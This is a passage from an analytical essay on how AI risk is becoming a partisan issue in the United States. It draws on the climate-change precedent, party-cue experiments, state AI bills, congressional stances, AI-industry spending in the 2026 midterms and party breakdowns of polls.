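Climate change was at first a concern for both parties. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Then Al Gore, vice-president under Bill Clinton, became the country's best-known advocate for action. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's publicity campaign of autumn 1997, which preceded the Kyoto climate conference, and found that the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart. Gore's film on climate change came out in 2006. Both presidential candidates in 2008 still supported a cap on carbon emissions, but a year later only eight Republicans in the House voted for one.

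Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that cues from Democratic politicians mattered more to Republicans' views on climate change than cues from Republican leaders, although many accounts assume that Republicans followed their own leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They then used software to measure how often each party's politicians appeared in news stories about climate change and what position they took. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party elites, especially Democrats.

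On this account, Republicans could learn that climate action was a Democratic cause from repeatedly seeing Gore on the news, without hearing it from Republican politicians. An earlier study of news coverage by the same two researchers found that Democratic messages were more common and more consistent than Republican ones, which would have made them easier to interpret.

A correlation between polls and news stories can't prove that one caused the other. Democratic politicians talk more about the climate when a bill is before Congress, and at those times Republicans also hear more about taxes and regulation from other sources. *Time to Wake Up*, which analyses party speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, finds that the legislative agenda on climate responded to news stories and outside events, so politicians were partly reacting to these. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment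 on party cues with 3,000 Americans. The results support their interpretation, but they recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks whose users aren't typical of the country.

Other experiments on reactions to opponents give mixed results. *Updating amidst Disagreement* found that people openly considered the other party's position when they also knew their own party's. *Endorsements vs. information*, a series of trials on Covid-19 messages, found that partisan endorsers often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement had opposite effects on different groups. The results may differ because of what else people know. If their own party has said little, as Republicans had for much of the climate debate, their opponents' enthusiasm may be the only hint they have about where their side belongs.

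Many American conservatives doubt both human-caused warming and evolution, but a general distrust of science doesn't seem to explain both. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their views of evolution. Climate opinion also varied with the amount of elite rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment. Zaller's theory predicts this pattern for beliefs people pick up from politics. Doubt about evolution presumably comes from church and family rather than from political leaders.

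Party cues weren't the only reason Republicans came to doubt climate change. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent years promoting doubt. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) also argued that Republicans doubted the problem because they disliked the usual proposed solution, regulation. Both explanations matter for AI, because regulation would hurt some very rich companies and the people most worried about AI usually ask for regulation. Neither explanation depends on what Democrats say, so Republicans could lose concern about a risk even if Democrats stayed quiet about it.

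### Party labels and AI

AI looked like a promising subject for cooperation between the parties until about 2022, but *How new issues become polarized* describes fewer opportunities since then. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports early signs of a split among the public in a daily survey, where Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the time of the 2024 election. The author suggested that Democrats might have soured on AI because of Elon Musk's connection with it, or that Republicans might have warmed to it because their party was about to take power. But a shift around an election has many possible causes, and separating them requires an experiment.

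*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports a June 2024 experiment with about 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some people read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, some read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. The researchers then asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately "for the time being".

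Among people who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a halt. Reading about deception by either party made Democrats significantly more supportive of one. If party loyalty had driven their answers, Republican deception should have alarmed them more than deception by their own party. People also disapproved of their own party's deception but didn't think less of the party.

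That experiment presents a party as misusing AI, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a party warns against AI, as an elite cue on AI risk would. The samples also weren't representative.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether an imaginary candidate's position on AI made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws. Each person considered one candidate, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for the power plants that data centres need.

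Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. The effect of supporting preemption depended on where voters lived. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among both Republican and Democratic voters, even though Trump was promoting it. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters favoured candidates who backed it. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting their own votes, but they assigned the candidates' parties and positions at random, so the comparisons between candidates are fair.

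This experiment tests whether a policy changes how voters see a politician, whereas an elite cue changes how voters see a policy by showing them who supports or opposes it. The same survey came close to testing a cue too. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements by Pope Leo XIV, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, without seeing who had made them. 44% of voters agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man". If a random half of the voters had seen his name, the difference in agreement between the two halves would have measured his influence.

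A November 2025 poll gives a rough idea of how party labels might affect opinion. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress first asked about a bill to stop states regulating AI, without mentioning a party. On that question, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans supported letting states make their own laws, a gap of 10 points. Demand Progress later told respondents that Republicans wanted to put the measure into a military funding bill and Democrats opposed this, and gave each side's argument. This time 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans favored keeping it out, a gap of 33 points.

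The labels can't be credited with all of the extra 23 points, because the second question also brought in the military, the funding bill and two new arguments. Republicans also shifted more toward being unsure than toward their party's position, which is odd for a loyal party. The share who weren't sure was 11% without the labels and 25% with them, while the share on the Republican side of the question rose only from 41% to 44%. Many Republicans seem to have abandoned the Democrats' position once they knew whose it was, without adopting their own party's. Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change would predict roughly this pattern.

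None of this work measures whether a leader can change belief in AI risk itself. No published experiment appears to have randomly attributed a warning about losing control of AI to a Democratic leader, a Republican leader or nobody, and then asked people how likely they thought such a loss of control was. It wouldn't be hard to run. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of *δ* between two groups, each needs about

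*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

people, where *p* is the share who would call the danger likely. If *p* is a half and the effect is 5 points, that comes to 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 Republicans for the three versions and as many Democrats. A large polling company could do it in a couple of weeks.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when people come to see an AI system as belonging to the other party. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. Over three rounds, the chatbot tried to talk each person out of a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial.

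Beforehand, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Trump for Democrats or with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, for Republicans. Agreement with the mistaken view, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. The warning therefore removed

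(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

of the chatbot's effect, with a 95% range of 16 to 40%. The share of people who dropped the mistaken view altogether fell from 34% to 22%.

People who saw the strong warning wrote and argued more than the others, so they hadn't stopped listening. That fits Kahan's idea that people work to defend their side. But the effect was no larger among the strongest partisans, and it appeared whether or not their party held the mistaken view, which suggests ordinary distrust of a biased source.

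DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment qualifies the hopeful result from Tappin's team, although it wasn't about AI risk. Participants in the Tappin study found an argument persuasive even though they knew their leader disagreed with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants thought the argument came from the other side, which reduced its persuasive effect by more than a quarter. Being identified with the opposing party may hurt a campaign more than opposition from its audience's own party leader.

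### Should AI safety advocates want partisan allies?

AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to fund and work with partisan groups. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued for doing so. He was responding to the worry that such groups would polarise the issue and that donors who funded one party's allies would put off the other. Lovely agreed that hostility from the right would be bad, but he doubted that partisan support causes it when a cause is popular and prominent.

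Lovely's main examples are about pressure on presidents. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both times under fierce partisan criticism. Joe Biden's handling of the border was unpopular, and Republican attacks didn't make him want to loosen border policy. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock, whose cameras read number plates, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Lovely concludes that politicians look better for backing a popular cause and don't damage its reputation. He thinks only Trump may be able to bring about a pause in frontier AI, and that persuading him will take allies with large audiences, most of which are partisan.

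Toscano and Stone's experiment supports the first half of that conclusion, since candidates of both parties gained from promising to hold AI companies responsible for harm to children. GM food offers some support for the second half, since Sanders and the California Democrats took up GM labelling and Republicans' views of GM food didn't visibly worsen.

Climate change is the obvious counterexample, because broad agreement didn't prevent a partisan divide. In Pew's 2014 survey, majorities of both parties saw solid evidence of warming, but the gap between the parties was still wide. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the prominence of Democratic advocates helped create that gap. Lovely's examples don't address this danger because they concern what presidents did rather than what voters believed, and a president can retreat from an unpopular policy while his own supporters go on defending it.

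The two sides also have different time frames in mind. Lovely wants a decision from Trump within about two years, and the climate split took much longer than that to develop. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon might reasonably accept a partisan divide in the 2030s in exchange for a pause now. That trade-off looks worse if the restrictions have to survive several changes of government.

The climate case also gives only limited support to those who fear alienating the right. It is one issue, its opponents were rich and organised, and the experiments suggest that any single partisan messenger does modest harm. In the geoengineering study, a messenger from the other party lowered support by about 0.4 points out of 10. The Covid-19 trials are more worrying for Lovely, because partisan endorsers often reduced overall willingness to vaccinate, while expert guidance often helped and rarely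 divided people. But doctors who recommend a vaccine speak for a profession that broadly agrees, and AI researchers don't yet have that level of agreement about AI risk.

Lovely makes one exception, for donors as notorious as George Soros or Charles Koch, whose money a group on the other side might refuse. This concedes part of the opposing case, because an advocate can become as notorious as a donor, as Gore did. Lovely also recommends funding right-wing groups that worry about AI, and the evidence supports this advice better than his claim that partisan champions do no harm. Republicans who hear the warning from other Republicans have less reason to treat it as the other side's idea.

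## Where American politicians stand on AI risk

State legislatures began to regulate AI in 2019, while Congress passed very little on the subject. In *How new issues become polarized*, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff looked at why some of these early laws won votes from both parties and others didn't. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four cases of new regulation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

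### What makes an AI bill partisan

The team describes four partisan triggers, which are features of a bill that can set the parties against each other: the problem the sponsors say they are solving, the policy tool (such as a disclosure rule or a ban), the stakeholders who argue about the bill, and the policy area it falls into (such as policing or insurance). Partisan conflict is most likely when one of these connects AI to a party-owned issue, meaning one on which a party already has a settled reputation and position, such as racial justice or the size of government.

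Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that helps judges decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and an opponent replied that no such bias existed. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued for transparency instead, since nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect the documents behind it. The Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously.

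Republicans also had a business reason to regulate. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting the bill. Those companies lose business when software leads judges to release people without bail.

Colorado's 2021 law on insurance was milder in some ways, because it only required insurers to test their own pricing systems and report the results, and had no enforcement. But its supporters presented it as a remedy for racial discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote.

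All four triggers were present in the insurance fight, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered. Colorado's facial recognition law a year later helps a little. It also concerned racial discrimination, and it was stricter, since it temporarily barred police and public schools from buying more of the software. Yet some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance law. This time six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it, and because the bill also covered schools, the debate didn't turn into the usual one about crime.

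The survey of legislators shows a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. The last five rows of the table give the share who thought the risks of a particular use of AI outweighed its benefits.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% | +29 |
| Personalised recommendations are too risky | 53% | 48% | +5 |
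| Self-driving vehicles are too risky | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Automating jobs is too risky | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Police use is too risky | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Autonomous weapons are too risky | 65% | 29% | +36 |

The team emailed 7,355 legislators and only about 2% took part, presumably those more interested in AI than their colleagues. About 43 were Democrats and 84 were Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points, even if respondents were typical. The 12-point gap on jobs could easily be due to chance. The gaps on policing and weapons are less likely to be, but they probably reflect older disagreements about the police and the military more than views on AI.

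Jacobson's team also suspects that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI was judging their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race. Democrats may have seen the weak original rule as a first step toward a stronger one, and Republicans as a way to avoid one.

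The four state cases concerned bail, job interviews, insurance and cameras, which all fit easily into existing disputes. None was about losing control of AI. That risk isn't obviously either party's issue, although any proposal to license AI companies would raise the familiar question of how big government should be.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected county, city and township officials. It put the same questions to 524 officials in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

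Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the party gap from 32 points to 16. If each survey round included about 200 officials from each party, the margin of error on that 16-point drop is about 12 points, so the gap probably narrowed, though perhaps by much less than half.

Democratic and Republican officials had broadly similar expectations of AI. Most thought it would increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and the share expecting it to do more harm than good by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. The parties differed more on remedies, with Democrats more supportive of nearly all those Hatz and colleagues asked about, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair.

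So a surge of attention to AI doesn't have to divide the parties. But the second survey ended in June 2023, when officials in both parties were reacting mainly to the same new product and neither party's national leaders had done much about AI.

### What presidents have signalled

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included new safety and security standards and protections for workers. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. By then, anyone who followed the news could have linked Democrats with caution about AI and Republicans with wanting to develop it quickly.

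In May 2025, House Republicans tried to use a budget bill to preempt state AI laws by barring states from enforcing them for ten years. Forty state attorneys general opposed the plan, including Republicans from Tennessee and New Hampshire, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Anusha Mathur writes in NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* that the plan had become so unpopular that Republican senators had almost no choice, so the vote overstates how much senators agreed.

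Republican leaders tried again later that year to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, but had to leave it out. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order like this can't cancel a state law, but it made his position clear.

Trump has been less consistent since, and by June 2026 he had issued another order that added some oversight of AI companies. In September, people inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned that AI could end humanity. A House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

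Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's reporting. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

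A Republican who takes cues from Trump could therefore conclude that AI companies need auditors but that the law shouldn't require them. That message is fairly clear about regulation but vague about danger. Wanting auditors suggests that AI could do harm, but Trump has praised the technology much more loudly than he has warned about it.

In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems that show listed warning signs, and would pause advanced development. It hasn't become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

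### How Congress divides

Mathur tried to sort every member of Congress by their stance on AI for NOTUS, a Washington news site, using their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. She found enough material on 256 members, although her party totals add up to 255. Among them, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Less than 15% of each party held the opposite view from these groups.

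Her figure for critical Democrats was higher at first. When she emailed members to check her labels, anxious press officers asked her to move their bosses from "critical" to "mixed", and she ended up moving about a dozen Democrats. Without those changes, nearly 70% of Democrats would have been labeled critical, a mirror image of the Republicans. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive.

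Newsweek found much less division. It scored every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security the averages were 4.4 and 3.9, according to another edition of *Media Monitor* (2026).

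The methods explain some of this conflict. Mathur gave each member one label and counted calls for faster AI infrastructure permits as a positive view of AI, so arguments about data centres probably affected her totals. Newsweek's averages could hide strong disagreements among individual members. But these differences in method don't settle what happened with regulation. Both Republicans and Democrats told Mathur that it divided them. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said that Democrats "tend to want a heavier hand".

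Neither exercise separately measures the fear of losing control of AI. Zephaniah Roe came closer in January 2026 with *What Washington Says About AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people can. Roe used one AI model to collect statements by every member of Congress and another to score them. The first model found nothing substantial from 151 members. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

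Roe's list of those members has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent, so expecting very powerful AI had nothing to do with party. The two parties did differ in how much they feared it. Roe's notes describe nine of the ten Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, and one of those four is a "maybe". Most of the other Republicans were worried about losing a race to China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if that happened, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

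Mace and Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, are both alarmed about AI, but Mace's concerns are a reason to speed up development and Sherman's are a reason to slow it down. Sherman compared the arrival of a more intelligent species with what our ancestors did to the Neanderthals. Democrats also talk about a race. In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp quotes a Utah Republican who worried that members repeated the phrase so often that it was losing its force.

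The numbers in Roe's list are tiny and the AI scores are noisy, as Roe admits. Still, Republicans have raised the subject without prompting from their leaders. At a House hearing in June 2025 on competition with China, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". *Congress Asks Better Questions* also praises Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, for asking about the surprises that could follow if AI took over AI research.

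More members have spoken up since then. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators (42% of the Senate) and 120 representatives (28% of the House) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but checked the House less thoroughly. The totals don't separate the parties, and Democrats will have more than 42 senators, so the list could be evenly mixed or almost entirely Democratic.

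### Divisions inside each party

Josh Hawley is the best-known Republican who favours strict rules. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require government testing of the most advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request. Developers that ignored the law would be fined at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan that covered possible licensing and assessed existential risk.

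This is about as far from Trump's position as a Republican can get. Hawley doesn't seem to have persuaded many colleagues, since AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one co-sponsor, a Democrat. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

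Other Republicans have worried about extreme risks. In 2024, before Trump's return to office, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced models. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, lists biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, all of which involve people misusing AI. Romney has since left the Senate.

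Some Republicans dismiss the warnings altogether. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who called the apocalyptic talk of September 2026 a money grab by AI companies, which they also distrust. Raw Story is a left-leaning outlet that often runs stories that make Republicans look foolish, so the ones it chose may not be typical. If the view that the warnings are a money grab spread, it would give voters a cue that the danger isn't real. It would also appeal to Republican politicians, because they could attack Silicon Valley and reject its warnings at the same time.

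Preemption divides Republicans for other reasons. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming supports a basic level of federal control, but she told Raw Story that even people who share her view can't agree on what that level should be (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's proposed moratorium on AI data centres "idiocy". In the same month, March 2026, Josh Gottheimer said that the House Democrats' commission on AI, which he co-chairs, still had to "put together the Democratic perspective", so the party can't have been sending voters a very clear position.

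Industry money may explain some of the hesitation. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told NOTUS that the industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". The Democrats who didn't want to be called critical may also have been sincere, since some share the Republicans' fear of China.

In 2026, a House Democrat joined a Republican to introduce a bill that combined national safety guidelines with preemption of state rules. Such a trade has powerful opponents on the left. The Miami Herald reported that the Democrats' commission refused to negotiate from a draft bill that included preemption, and that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the preemption. Ted Lieu, a member of the Democratic leadership, replied that the commission "only speaks for itself".

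Senators from both parties were working on a safety bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) named OpenAI as the strongest supporter of the talks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes proposals that both parties made after recent cyber incidents raised fears that developers would lose control of their models. These efforts are evidence against a simple party split over the danger. But *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026) reported little agreement on whether Washington should intervene at all.

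### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two groups of political committees, both with money from the AI industry, fought over regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

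Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so voters couldn't tell from a candidate's party which side of the AI argument the candidate's donors were on. Many probably didn't know that AI companies were paying for the advertisements.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

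*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the networks becoming more cautious in the general election, changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

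*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost and that Democrats won control of Congress. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The evidence that voters punished politicians for supporting AI is mixed.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, or 87%, were AI boosters. (It also says that two of five defeated Republican senators makes 60%, which it doesn't.) But most Republicans in Congress are boosters. If the true share is 70%, as Mathur's count suggests, the chance that 15 Republicans picked at random would include at least 13 boosters is

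15 × 7 × 0.7¹³ × 0.3² + 15 × 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. Mathur and Newsweek defined enthusiasm for AI differently, so this is only a rough check. Even so, the result looks much like what would happen if voters had turned against Republicans for other reasons.

White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. This figure can mislead in the same way as the previous one, because most of the money came from cryptocurrency. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's share at $170 million, including $64 million in an Ohio Senate race that it lost.

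Voters did hear about electricity. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, more than the $79 million that both AI networks spent in total. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". Trump had written in August that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Some Republicans tried to avoid the backlash. Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for the data centres' power lines, but it failed and he lost his race.

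### Danger or remedy?

A voter who heard a member of Congress talk about AI could often guess the member's party, but how often would depend on the subject. On Roe's list, the members who expected very powerful AI were equally divided, so the guess would be no better than a coin toss. Of the 14 who also worried about safety, ten were Democrats or Sanders, who sits with them. That makes the guess right about 71% of the time. For general attitudes to AI, which in Mathur's count include views on regulation and data centres, the chance that a critic is a Democrat is

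60 / (60 + 15) = 80%

if the parties are equally large. These three figures come from different methods, and the first two from about 20 people, so the order matters more than the exact numbers. Politicians are also easier to sort by party than voters are.

Each party in Washington now has a fairly clear position on data centres. Democrats mostly push for more formal regulation and Trump for less, but there are enough exceptions in both parties that an inattentive voter might miss the pattern. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

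Politicians still give voters mixed cues on whether AI could escape human control, mainly because Republicans disagree with one another. A Republican voter could hear from Hawley that the danger is serious, from one of his colleagues that warnings about it are a money grab, and from Trump that the companies will deal with it. Democrats are more united, but they talk less about loss of control than about electricity bills. A Democratic voter could easily have come to hate data centres during the 2026 campaign without ever hearing about loss of control.

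That may change in January, when Democrats take over the congressional committees and choose what to hold hearings on. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, says that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today". If such warnings come mostly from Democrats, Republican voters could start to associate them with the Democratic Party, even if Trump doesn't criticize them. Merkley and Stecula think something similar happened with climate change.

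## What American polls show about party and AI risk

Democrats and Republicans give pollsters fairly similar answers about whether AI threatens humanity. They often disagree more about whether AI is developing too fast and whether the government should do more about it. Democrats are now more worried on those questions, though Republicans used to be more worried in Pew Research Center's surveys.

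### How the parties changed places

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans were more concerned at first. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the shares were 50% and 51%, narrowing the gap from 13 points to 1.

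Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. If about 2,300 people from each party answered each time, with a design effect of 1.4, sampling error could produce a change of about 5 points.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI at 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried, but the national total barely moved because the two changes nearly cancelled out. The parties may have been level in 2025 only because their trends were crossing, so the similar total in 2026 doesn't show that they are still level.

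Pew's question is about AI in daily life, not catastrophe. Someone can be more concerned than excited because of fake videos, their children's homework or their own job without ever having thought about AI escaping human control.

### Sorting the polls by what they ask

Other pollsters have asked about the danger more directly, but they don't all recruit respondents in the same way. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also use randomly recruited panels. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises AP-NORC's latest results on AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg center interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer.

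Fox News's pollsters pick registered voters at random from a national voter file (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). YouGov (2026) surveys people who have signed up and are paid to take part, so its samples are less certain to resemble the country. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed voters online. The University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the national poll that Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

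The table sorts these polls by subject. All of them come from universities, research centres or news organisations rather than campaigners.

| Subject | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop (Pew), June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| General concern | AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 41% | 36% | +5 |
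| Threat to humanity | AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| Pace | AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Pace | AI in the US is developing too fast | Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Regulation | Rules should put protecting the public ahead of innovation | Balara (Fox News), May 2026, 1,002 voters | 83% | 77% | +6 |
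| Regulation | The government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Regulation | The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| China | Light regulation is a bigger risk than letting a country like China take the lead | Napolitan News Service, March 2026, 1,000 voters | 42% | 48% | −6 |
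| Other countries | The US should coordinate with other countries | Balara (Fox News), May 2026, 1,002 voters | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 |
| Trust | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop (Pew), March 2025, 3,605 adults | 36% | 54% | −18 |

The gaps between the parties range from −18 to +22 points, all well below the 44-point gap in 2014 on the causes of climate change.

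### Is AI moving too fast?

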